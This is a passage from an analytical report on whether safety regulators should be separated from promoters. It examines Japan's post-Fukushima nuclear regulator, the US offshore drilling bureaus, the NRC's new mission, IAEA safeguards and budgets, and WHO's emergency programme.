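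The parliamentary inquiry had its own interests. *Lessons From Fukushima*, which compares four investigations of the disaster, found that each investigation's sponsor expected the others to be biased. But the inquiry was independent of the ministry, and its account of the regulators did not depend on any one theory of how the reactors failed.

The AEC's leaders had their own promotional program to protect. Japan's safety agency had the further problem of capture, because it deferred to a company that knew more than it did. A new ministry alone would not end that deference, and the inquiry warned that changing the names of institutions would not be enough.

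In September 2012, Japan replaced the safety agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. It belongs administratively to the environment ministry, but its five commissioners make their own decisions, and the prime minister needs parliament's consent to appoint them. The reform brought together tasks that several ministries had shared and restricted staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Officials who expect to go back to the industry ministry have a reason not to annoy it. The authority can also apply new safety standards to old reactors. In November 2024, it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, the first refusal under the post-Fukushima standards.

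But the authority has lost some of its power. The 2012 reform limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. In 2023, parliament moved the decision on operating periods to a law under the industry ministry, which promotes nuclear power, and allowed plants to make up for some of the time they had spent shut down. The authority remains separate from the ministry and still inspects ageing reactors. Most of its five commissioners accepted the change, but one, Akira Ishiwatari, voted against the authority's own part of the plan.

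### Offshore drilling, split and rejoined

The US Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and enforced safety rules. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped from the well. In January 2011, President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also found that combining leasing, revenue collection and safety enforcement had confused the Service's goals and made it more open to outside pressure.

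The Service already had a separate division for revenue collection, but the conflict between developing offshore oil quickly and developing it safely remained. Over several administrations, the Service tried to make companies run a documented safety management system. The industry objected, and the Service adopted the requirement only in September 2010, after the spill. The Service also proposed expanding the reporting of accidents and other incidents, but dropped the proposal when the White House budget office agreed with the industry about the cost. A separate safety agency would have faced the same budget office. It might also have been just as short of money, since the Service's budget for leasing, environmental and regulatory work had stayed flat or fallen for 20 years while deepwater production boomed.

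By late 2011, the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, had divided the Minerals Management Service into a leasing bureau, a safety bureau and a revenue office. The National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill welcomed the plan but went further, proposing a safety agency with its own statute, a technically qualified director serving for five or six years, and a budget paid by the industry, whose inspection fees then covered only about 3% of the regulator's costs. The Commission also urged Congress to make the reorganization permanent.

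Congress never wrote the split into law, so another secretary could undo it without a vote. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order Doug Burgum signed on 10 July 2026, merged the leasing and safety bureaus and left the revenue office separate. It justifies the merger on the grounds that reviews of the spill blamed the companies, that the safety rules adopted since then remain in force, and that the bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems. The companies did make the immediate mistakes, but the order omits the commission's criticism of the old agency.

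Proposed staff cuts are a further worry. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), a news article reposted by Rep. Jared Huffman's office, reports that the administration proposed to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%. Burgum told Congress that the savings would come from support staff and that he wanted more inspectors. The commission's lead investigator called the merger "exceedingly reckless", while Walter Cruickshank, a former longtime offshore regulator, thought that a well-designed merged agency could still focus on safety. Much of the design is unfinished, and the order gives the new agency's director nine months to set clear lines of authority for safety enforcement and a year to report on inspections.

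Events since the merger are weak evidence about its effects. Within weeks, Interior proposed to relax safety requirements for drilling in the Arctic (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*), but the Trump administration had tried this once before, when the bureaus were separate. The merged agency's acting director also left for Halliburton, one of the companies blamed for the spill (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*), but officials of a separate safety bureau can take industry jobs too, unless the law stops them.

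### The NRC's new mission

The NRC is still a separate agency, but its purpose has changed. According to a summary in its files, the NRC once told a critic who objected to it promoting nuclear power that Congress had created it solely to regulate the commercial industry. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The statement the NRC adopted in January 2025 still begins with public health and safety, but it describes the agency as "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

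A regulator can be efficient without promoting the industry, since it can reject a bad application quickly. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went further. It set a national aim of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, ordered a rewrite of the NRC's regulations, and limited decisions on new reactors to 18 months. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as an instruction to the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. That comes close to a promotional mandate, though the NRC does not finance or build anything.

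The White House also increased its control over the NRC's leaders. A February 2025 order extended White House review of major regulations to independent agencies. In June 2025, Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

By late 2026, the NRC had changed how it reviews reactors:

- In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called possibly the most consequential in a generation.
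- On 22 October it finalized a rule that lets applicants use results from reactors tested by the energy and defence departments. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) adds that applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.
- On 30 October it finalized faster procedures for hearings in which someone contests a licence. It aims to resolve most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months.
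- In November it announced a rule to narrow the work of the advisory committee that had objected to the 1956 breeder.

Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC's advisory committee will concentrate on novel designs and other safety-significant issues, a change the committee's chairman supports. Concentrating experts on hard problems makes sense, but serious accidents can also start with familiar equipment, as Three Mile Island did with a stuck valve in a conventional plant. The effect on safety will depend largely on who decides which issues are significant and whether the committee can take up a matter that the NRC would rather leave alone.

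These changes are procedural, and it is far too early to look for their effect on accidents. A better early test would be whether reviewers can miss a deadline when they have an unanswered safety question. The model of competing tasks predicts that reviewers will shift effort towards meeting deadlines, because missed deadlines are easier to measure than overlooked faults.

### When caution has a cost

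Supporters of these reforms argue that a regulator judged only on safety will be too cautious, because it is blamed for accidents at plants it approved but rarely for plants that were never built. Trump complained in his order that the NRC tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard for the drawbacks, and that only two of the reactors it had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Licensing delays can also reduce safety by keeping an old reactor or a coal plant running while its replacement waits for approval.

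Suppose that an old reactor has a 10 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident each year. A new design would cut this to 1 in 100,000, but a hidden fault raises its risk to 2 in 100,000. The regulator could approve the new reactor at once, or spend five years finding and fixing the fault while the old one runs. Over 45 years, immediate approval gives a total risk of about 45 × 2 = 90 in 100,000. The five-year review gives 5 × 10 + 40 × 1, which is also 90. A six-year review would make the public less safe than immediate approval, even though it found a real fault.

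The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the new reactor replacing the old one. If it is an addition, the review doesn't keep a riskier reactor running, and the careful route adds a risk of only 40 in 100,000. The order's aim of quadrupling capacity implies many additions, although some of those reactors could replace coal plants, which harm people through air pollution.

Recent projects also give good reason to doubt that the NRC explains most of the missing reactors. It licensed two new units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, but the first did not enter service until 2023, after years of construction delays and huge cost overruns. It licensed two more in South Carolina, which their owners abandoned half-built in 2017. Faster licensing would have helped these projects much less than better construction.

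Defenders of strict regulation also argue that the industry needs a regulator the public believes. In 1971, Schlesinger told the industry that its growth depended on a safe product and on public confidence. The AEC had withheld bad news about emergency cooling to protect nuclear power, and in Walker's account this secrecy damaged the agency's credibility and helped its critics. In Japan, every reactor was out of service by May 2012, including many that the tsunami had not touched.

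The reformers are right that delay can lead to deaths and that a safety agency has little reason to count those deaths. These points support giving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) more reviewers, dropping requirements that do little for safety, and making the agency explain long delays. They are a weaker argument for holding the NRC responsible for how many reactors the country builds. Congress and the Department of Energy can promote reactor construction, and Congress can openly overrule the NRC if it thinks the country should accept more risk.

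### What a split protects

Separating regulators from promoters helps most to keep the safety duty in the governing text, provided that a legislature makes the split. The NRC, which Congress created, has existed for more than 50 years, and *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how it survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. The offshore safety bureau was created by a secretary's order and lasted less than 15 years. Even a statute does not stop a legislature from adding a second goal, as the ADVANCE Act did, or moving a subject elsewhere, as Japan did in 2023.

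Separation also makes safety staff independent of promoters in the same organization. No one running a reactor program at the Department of Energy can order the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep a test result quiet. The commission is much less independent of the president, who chooses its members and, since 2025, has dismissed one of them and reviewed the commission's major rules.

A separate budget line makes safety money and staff easier to track but does not protect them. In 2026, while the offshore safety bureau was still separate, a House of Representatives spending bill proposed cutting its funds by 11%. An industry fee would help only if the government could not spend it on something else.

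Separation has a mixed effect on decision-makers' time. The NRC's commissioners, unlike the AEC's, do not run weapons and breeder programs, but the White House can still fill their agenda with licensing deadlines. The refusal at Tsuruga is the best evidence that separation can change what firms do, because the operator wanted to restart the reactor and could not. That refusal required a regulator that was outside the industry ministry and had enough expertise to dispute the company's geological claims.

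## Nuclear safeguards inside the IAEA

No single legislature can split the IAEA as Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. Governments founded the agency in 1957 mainly to spread nuclear energy, and its inspectors still answer to the same Director General as the engineers who help countries plan reactors. Inspection grew anyway, which suggests that it did not simply compete with promotion for effort. By the late 1970s safeguards were the agency's largest programme, according to *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), a guide from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, and they still are.

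### Technology in return for inspection

In a November 1945 declaration, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada made the sharing of nuclear knowledge conditional on safeguards that all sides could accept. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, dates the first public proposal for safeguards to this declaration. President Eisenhower took up the idea of an international agency in December 1953, in the speech that gave the "Atoms for Peace" policy its name.

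Eisenhower mainly wanted to slow the arms race by having the United States and the Soviet Union hand over so much bomb material that neither could launch a knockout first strike. Fischer's *Looking back* lists this among four tasks Eisenhower had in mind, none of which was likely to be achieved soon when the agency opened in 1957. The superpowers kept their material, so the agency took on the more modest work of helping its members use nuclear energy and checking that they did not misuse the help.

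Article II of the IAEA Statute puts promotion first. The agency must try to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to the world's peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance to "further any military purpose". The second duty covered only what the agency supplied or supervised, so a state that built a reactor alone, or bought one directly from another country, had no obligation to accept inspections.

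Article III lists what the agency may do. Much of the list is promotional: assisting research, supplying materials and equipment, spreading information and training scientists. Paragraph A.5 authorizes the agency to "establish and administer safeguards" on its own projects, and on other nuclear activities if the states concerned ask for them. Paragraph A.6 authorizes it to set safety standards with almost the same limit, since they apply to the agency's own operations and to projects it assists, but to a state's other nuclear activities only "at the request of a State". In 1957, then, the agency's powers to inspect against diversion and to protect against reactor accidents had about the same legal strength.

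Poorer countries would get technology from supplier countries and accept inspection in return. Many of the intended recipients disliked the inspection requirement. Fischer (1997), in *Safeguards*, describes how the agency "cobbled together" its first safeguards system in 1961 over strong opposition from the Soviet Union, India and some other developing countries, with only lukewarm support from France. The system covered only research reactors. The Soviet Union began to support safeguards later in the 1960s, as it grew more worried about new nuclear powers, and from then on both superpowers wanted inspection to work.

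### How inspection became compulsory

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, strengthened the position of safeguards at the IAEA. Article III obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. In return, Article IV recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises wide exchange of technology. A majority at the IAEA cannot vote away the duty to accept inspection, because that duty lies in a separate treaty.

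Each state then concludes its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and the standard agreement binds both the state and the agency. *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* (Shea, 2006) points out that the agency must apply safeguards under these agreements, while its other programmes are voluntary and depend on available resources. An official who wants to move money from inspectors to reactor planning therefore faces a legal problem that the director of the imaginary dam agency did not.

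The agreements rest on bookkeeping. A state declares its nuclear material and sends the IAEA regular accounts. Inspectors check the accounts by counting containers, weighing them and measuring samples, and they use seals and cameras to keep track of material between visits. For each plant, they calculate the material unaccounted for:

starting stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 517 kg has 3 kg unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal, because measurements are imperfect and material sticks in pipes, so inspectors have to judge whether error could explain the difference. As a yardstick, the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb.

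The IAEA has a separate Department of Safeguards, headed by its own deputy director general. It has around 275 inspectors, according to an IAEA brochure. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in a column on the agency's finances, give a figure of 800, which probably includes other safeguards staff. They also report almost 3,000 verification visits and other field activities a year. States can limit the department's independence by rejecting individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the most experienced.

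The best evidence of the agency's independence comes from Iraq. In March 2003, when the United States was about to invade, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He was right, and he had contradicted the United States, the agency's largest contributor. The United States later tried and failed to block his third term.

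Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has not complied, the Statute directs it to tell all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also withdraw technical help, as it did in 2007 when it fully or partly suspended 22 projects in Iran. The agency's promotional work thus gives the Board a modest penalty of its own, though only the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force.

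### Who pays for the inspectors

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the operational regular budget for 2026 at €436.1 million, nearly all of it from assessed contributions. The table's last column adds capital spending, the technical cooperation programme and the voluntary contributions the agency still hoped to raise.

| Programme | Regular budget, 2026 (€ million) | Share of regular budget | All planned resources (€ million) |
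|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification (mostly safeguards) | 171.4 | 39% | 223.7 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 10% | 139.1 |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 11% | 91.3 |
| Nuclear techniques for development and environment | 48.5 | 11% | 152.8 |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% | 34.6 |
| Policy and administration | 94.6 | 22% | 117.3 |
| Total | 436.1 | 100% | 758.9 |

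Verification gets four times as much from the regular budget as nuclear safety and security does, but only about 29% of the IAEA's total planned resources. Voluntary contributions fund most of the technical cooperation programme, which is worth €129.1 million in 2026, and none of its money goes to verification.

This separation protects inspectors from the agency's other programmes and from its donors, but it also limits their numbers. WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA* summarizes a US Government Accountability Office finding that IAEA policy forbids using voluntary money for inspectors' salaries. The rule prevents a rich government from funding its own team of inspectors, but also from paying for extra ones in an emergency. World Nuclear News' *Amano calls for funding for IAEA safeguards activities* reports that Yukiya Amano, Director General from 2009 to 2019, complained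 that a 1.3% cut in the regular budget particularly hurt safeguards because the agency had to fund them from that budget.

For 2026 and 2027, members agreed to hold the budget at its 2025 level in cash terms, dropping a planned price adjustment of 3.8% a year. If costs rise at that rate, the €171.4 million for verification will buy only as much in 2027 as about €159 million did in 2025. Carlson and Tilemann trace this kind of budgeting to the Geneva Group, an alliance of mostly Western contributors that began imposing zero growth on UN bodies in the 1980s, regardless of what each body did.

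Developing countries complained instead that they were paying for safeguards inspections that mainly served richer countries' security. The agency responded with "shielding", under which poorer members paid less than their normal share of safeguards costs and richer ones made up the difference. Members also considered charging by use. A 1990 IAEA paper on financing listed possible factors such as the number of nuclear plants in a state and the days inspectors spent there.

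The IAEA General Conference, where all members sit, resolved in *The Financing of Safeguards* (2000) to phase out shielding over 7 to 25 years, with the longest period for the least developed countries. According to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), 122 members still count as "shielded", but only the least developed countries pay less than their full rate, and they pay 88% of it. For one of these countries with a base rate of 0.01%, the discount in 2026 is about €2,100 on a total bill of roughly €42,000.

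Shielding kept safeguards contributions low for the governments that cared least about inspections. Ending it was fairer to the 32 members that had paid the difference, but it gave many more governments a small reason to resist the next increase in the safeguards budget.

The longer-running demand was for balance between safeguards and technical assistance. In 1982 the General Conference asked for a review of how the agency could better serve developing countries. In a 1995 IAEA Board record, Indonesia's representative argued that assistance was one of the agency's main roles under Article II, so members should finance it on the same footing as safeguards. They never did, but in practice a larger safeguards budget had to come with something for technical cooperation. Shea adds that the Director General refused proposals to cut other programmes to pay for safeguards. A substantial increase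 in the safeguards budget took years of persuasion.

The demand for balance between safeguards and technical cooperation has slowed the growth of safeguards, but it has probably also made them safer from cuts. Governments that want cancer clinics and crop research have little reason to attack the inspectors' budget if funding for technical cooperation tends to rise with it. It is hard to say which effect has been larger, since there is no IAEA without technical cooperation to use as a comparison.

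### Reactor safety in the same agency

The IAEA's safety mandate began with almost the same wording as its safeguards mandate, but no treaty like the NPT ever strengthened it. The agency writes detailed safety standards, which are mostly advisory, though many governments build them into national law. Teams of foreign experts review a plant or a regulator only when the government invites them, and the government decides what to do with their advice. Plant managers who have asked for help may be franker about their problems than those facing an inspector, but governments may never request reviews of the plants that need them most.

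The Soviet government kept quiet about the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 until monitors in Sweden picked up the fallout. Governments responded to the disaster by adopting two conventions that September, one requiring states to notify others of an accident that might affect them and the other on sending help.

Governments did not agree on accident prevention until 1994, when they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Members must report on their own reactors and answer other members' questions at regular meetings. They must also effectively separate their nuclear regulator from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Japan joined in the 1990s but kept its regulator inside the industry ministry until after the Fukushima accident. Because the convention has no inspectors or penalties, other members could only question Japan about this arrangement.

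After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Amano proposed that IAEA experts review randomly chosen reactors. The action plan members adopted that September only encouraged them to volunteer for reviews. Switzerland then proposed amending the convention to require stronger protection against the release of radioactive material, for old reactors as well as new ones. Several states objected, including the United States, and in 2015 members settled for a declaration with no legal force. Many countries improved backup power and flood defences after Fukushima, but their national regulators ordered most of this work.

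The IAEA planned to spend €150.1 million of its regular budget on carrying out safeguards in 2026, compared with €12.2 million on the safety of nuclear installations. Nuclear security, which aims to stop theft and sabotage, had €7.3 million from the regular budget and depended on another €43 million that the agency had yet to raise from donors.

The safety staff still do valuable work. IAEA teams have stayed at the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine for most of the war, and Carlson and Tilemann count more than 360 public reports on conditions there. In May 2026, a drone strike forced the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates to use emergency diesel generators. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that the agency-trained shift on duty had responded well. In both cases, though, the agency needed the host's cooperation.

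The IAEA promotes nuclear energy alongside its work on both safeguards and safety, so promotion alone cannot explain why safeguards became compulsory and safety did not. The difference came mostly from the interests of powerful states. The United States and the Soviet Union both feared the emergence of new nuclear powers, but neither wanted foreign inspectors ruling on the safety of its own reactors. Governments also have their own reasons to prevent accidents at home, whereas a government secretly building a bomb has no such reason to cooperate with inspectors.

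### Iraq and the limits of bookkeeping

By 1990, safeguards had legal force, reserved money and a professional staff, but inspectors still missed Iraq's weapons programme. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working to enrich uranium in buildings and at sites it had not declared. Inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

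The agency had been very good at checking whether a state's accounts of its nuclear material were correct, but had done little to check whether they were complete. Its safeguards department could therefore meet all its targets for inspections and matched inventories while missing a bomb programme in the next building.

The Board affirmed in 1992 that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. The agency soon used this authority in North Korea, where laboratory analysis had contradicted the government's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused the inspection in 1993, and the Board reported it to the Security Council. Inspectors had found the problem, but other governments could not agree on how to stop it, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

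In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens what a state must disclose and where inspectors can go. A state that adopts it must describe its uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle and manufacture of key equipment such as enrichment centrifuges, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, often within 24 hours, and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared work. The US Government Accountability Office's *IAEA Has Strengthened Its Safeguards and Nuclear Security Programs* (2005) found that the agency had improved its search for secret programmes, though the rest of the report's title warns of remaining weaknesses.

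States can choose whether to adopt the Additional Protocol. Most have, but Brazil and Egypt have long declined. Iran never ratified it but applied it for a few years after 2003 and again from 2016 to 2021.

### Iran and the cash crisis of 2026

In June 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined. Inspectors had been due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day the strikes began. They have never seen it, and the agency does not know exactly where it is, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

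IAEA records show that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, but all field inspections stopped when war broke out again in February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspections resumed in June at the Bushehr power plant, which was still the only site inspected in the most recent quarter. Iran argues that normal inspections cannot resume while the US president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again.

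The IAEA cannot account for 440.9 kg of Iranian uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That amount contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the agency defines as a significant quantity. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but inspectors have not checked it since June 2025. The agency has lost continuity of knowledge, so even after access resumes, inspectors will have to reconstruct where the material has been.

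Decision-makers have paid attention to the problem. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand a full account of the uranium (ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure*, 2026). In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Council imposed sanctions after the earlier report, but Murphy, in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), judged concrete action unlikely this time because Russia and China can veto it. At the Council in October, Grossi pressed for immediate access, but Iran was still refusing in November.

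None of this has much to do with the agency's promotional work. The inspectors are ready to return, and Grossi has reported no technical obstacle. Roberts (2012) warned in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that more money and better technology would not help unless countries decided what to do after the IAEA detected a violation. Iran is a harsh example because other states used force, and the inspectors lost much of what they knew as a result.

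The agency's finances deteriorated at the same time. In June 2026, the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) repeated Grossi's warning that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members had not paid that year's contributions. In a separate statement, the EU put unpaid regular contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment.

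The United States and China are together responsible for 45% of the regular budget, and Carlson and Tilemann complain that both have increasingly paid late. The agency did not stop work in August, since inspectors were at Bushehr in mid-September, but the crisis continued that month. The only penalty for not paying is losing the right to vote, and it applies only to members more than two years in arrears. A large contributor can therefore withhold money from the agency for a long time without penalty. Rules that stop managers from spending safeguards money on other things do little to protect safeguards when the money does not arrive.

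### The case against promotion, and the reply

Critics object to the bargain's effect on budgets, but their more basic objection is that an agency that helps spread nuclear technology also helps create the material its inspectors must watch. Roberts expected nuclear power to spread to new countries and new kinds of facilities, including riskier ones. Material under safeguards grew by nearly a quarter between 2010 and 2018, and the IAEA expects much more if governments fulfil their pledges to triple nuclear capacity.

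Some statistical evidence supports this worry. The political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that states receiving IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But governments that already wanted a bomb had good reason to request such help, so the correlation may partly reflect ambitions that came before the aid.

Little of the IAEA's technical cooperation budget goes to nuclear power. Of the €129.1 million planned for 2026, €75 million was for uses such as cancer treatment, farming and water management, €34.1 million was for safety, and €6.9 million was for nuclear power. Radiotherapy machines do not produce plutonium, and companies and governments spend far more than €6.9 million on building reactors. The critics' case is much stronger against help with enrichment or reprocessing, which can yield bomb material directly,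 than against the programme as a whole.

Defenders of the bargain reply that most states would not have accepted inspection without it. The fight over the 1961 safeguards system and the inclusion of Article IV in the NPT make this plausible. If they are right, technical help and inspection would resemble the tasks in the earlier model that make each other easier, and splitting the agency in 1970 might have left the inspectors with fewer countries to inspect.

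Aid is now less important for getting states to accept safeguards. Members of the NPT must accept them whether or not they receive aid, and the main supplier countries refuse most nuclear sales to states that do not. Aid probably matters more for securing what governments can still withhold, such as acceptance of the Additional Protocol and votes for a larger safeguards budget. Ending it would save little money and could weaken the support inspectors need.

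Shea suggested a surcharge on nuclear electricity or new plants, which would address the critics' point more directly because safeguards funding would grow with the industry. Members have instead kept a contribution scale based largely on national income, so a new reactor adds to the inspectors' work without increasing their budget.

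## Outbreak response inside the World Health Organization

Outbreak work at the World Health Organization (WHO) competes with work on cancer, childbirth, clean air and everything else that affects health, rather than with the promotion of a dangerous technology. In an ordinary year, those other health issues matter far more to most WHO members than epidemics do. Outbreak response was never WHO's whole purpose, so the organization can't have drifted from a narrow founding mandate. But before 2014, it failed to keep money and staff on outbreaks between emergencies.

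### What governments owe under the Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations (2005), in force since 2007, bind nearly every country. A government must assess unusual outbreaks and tell WHO about any that might become an international emergency. It must keep an office that WHO can always reach, and it must build "core capacities", such as laboratories and disease surveillance, to detect and contain outbreaks. If it restricts travel or trade much more than WHO advises, it must give WHO its scientific reasons.

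WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of outside experts. A declaration can badly damage a country's trade and tourism for months, so WHO's willingness to make one against a government's wishes is a good test of its independence.

Governments have often neglected their duties under the International Health Regulations without facing consequences. The first review of the Regulations, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), called the lack of enforceable sanctions their most important structural shortcoming. Of the 128 states that answered a questionnaire, only about 10% reported having all the required capacities. By November 2014, more than two years after the original deadline, 64 states said they had them, 81 had asked for more time and 48 had said nothing.

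Governments' reporting to WHO is still patchy. In 2025, WHO sent governments 255 requests to verify possible outbreaks and other health threats, and they answered 61% within 24 hours, according to *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an analysis for the advocacy group Third World Network.

### Whose money it is

WHO's budget for 2014–15 was $3.98 billion, of which members' assessed contributions supplied 23%. Governments, foundations and other donors gave the rest voluntarily and usually earmarked it. Members had frozen their assessed contributions in cash terms for years. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts requested by WHO's governing board, reported that WHO's resources had lost a third of their purchasing power since 2000.

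Polio work received much more money under this system than outbreak response did. WHO allotted 36% of its African Region's 2014–15 budget to polio and 4% to outbreak and crisis response (WHO, 2014). Donors had been trying to eradicate polio for decades and could count the remaining cases, but nobody could count the epidemics that outbreak staff might prevent. The Ebola panel found that WHO had no core funds for emergency response, so it had to raise most of the money for each emergency after it had begun.

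### From SARS to Ebola

In 2003 SARS, a new coronavirus disease, spread from China to about two dozen countries. It threatened rich businesses as well as patients, and WHO received large amounts of private money. Governments then rewrote the International Health Regulations, largely because of what had gone wrong with SARS and bird flu.

The 2009 influenza pandemic was the first big test of the new rules. It killed fewer people than experts had feared, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger to enrich vaccine makers. The 2011 reviewers found no evidence of commercial influence. They concluded that the world was "ill-prepared" for a severe pandemic and recommended a reserve workforce and an emergency fund of at least $100 million.

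WHO's members received that advice in May 2011. The same month, WHO's budget fell by $500 million after the financial crisis, according to the health-law scholars Lawrence Gostin and Eric Friedman, cited in Medical Xpress (2015). Its emergency response unit lost nearly two-thirds of its staff, and the African office lost nine of its 12 emergency specialists. The journalist Sheri Fink, interviewed in WWNO's *Budget Cuts Hobble The World Health Organization's Ebola Response* (2014), said that WHO cut about 35% of the staff who worked on outbreaks across a wider group of departments, compared with 16% across the organization. This disproportionate cut meets the strict definition of drift.

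The next budget continued the shift. The table uses figures from Scientific American's *World Health Agency Gets a Grip on Its Budget*. The earlier amounts for the last three lines are calculated from the reported changes.

| Budget line ($ million) | 2012–13 | 2014–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak and crisis response | 469 | 228 | −51% |
| Preparedness, surveillance and response | about 217 | 287 | +32% |
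| Infectious diseases | 913 | 841 | −8% |
| Noncommunicable diseases | 264 | 318 | +20% |

Gaudenz Silberschmidt, an adviser to the Director-General, defended the cut in outbreak response, saying that it mainly reflected how hard such spending is to predict and that donors would give more if a crisis came. Meanwhile, WHO would help countries to handle outbreaks themselves. But the first two budget lines together still fell by about a quarter. The cut in outbreak response helped to fund the increase for noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease. That increase was easier to justify, since experts had long thought that WHO neglected these diseases.

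Ebola began spreading in Guinea in December 2013. WHO learned of it in March 2014 and declared an international emergency on 8 August, after nearly 1,000 people had died. Daniel Bausch, an Ebola specialist whom WHO sent to Sierra Leone that July, found only one WHO logistician in the country. *Ebola* (Busby, Grépin and Youde, 2016) reports that the epidemic had caused more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths by February 2016.

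The delay also had causes other than money. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found that experienced staff had sent warnings that either never reached senior leaders or did not persuade them. WHO was reluctant to challenge governments or hurt their economies. Criticism over an influenza pandemic that turned out fairly mild had also made it slower to raise the alarm about Ebola, a deadlier disease. More than 40 countries discouraged honest reporting by imposing restrictions beyond WHO's advice. These restrictions punished the countries that had reported cases and kept out some of the people and supplies they needed.

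The panel thought the outbreak "might have looked very different" if governments had put the same will and money into the Regulations over the previous five years. Nobody can prove this, and Ebola would have been dangerous anyway because the affected countries had such weak health systems. But the panel had to ask for a $100 million contingency fund four years after earlier reviewers had asked for one.

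### One programme and one line of command

The panel considered giving the job to a new agency or to another part of the UN. It estimated that a new agency would take one or two years to create, cost at least $100 million to set up and at least as much each year in overheads, and still depend on WHO for medical expertise. This is a practical version of Carrigan's argument against splitting agencies whose tasks need coordination. The panel therefore recommended rebuilding emergency work inside WHO, in a single centre under an independent board.

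In May 2016 the World Health Assembly, where all WHO members sit, approved a new programme for health emergencies. WHO's *World Health Assembly agrees new Health Emergencies Programme* gives the programme's budget for 2016–17 as $494 million, which is $160 million, or nearly half, more than WHO had planned to spend on emergencies. The approval allowed WHO to spend the money, but WHO still had to raise most of it.

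The more unusual change was in the chain of command. Governments in each of WHO's six regions choose a regional director, and these directors had largely run their own emergency work. The new programme had one workforce, one budget and one line of authority under an Executive Director. The Executive Director won the post by competition and ranked as a Deputy Director-General, so that emergency work would be hard to push aside.

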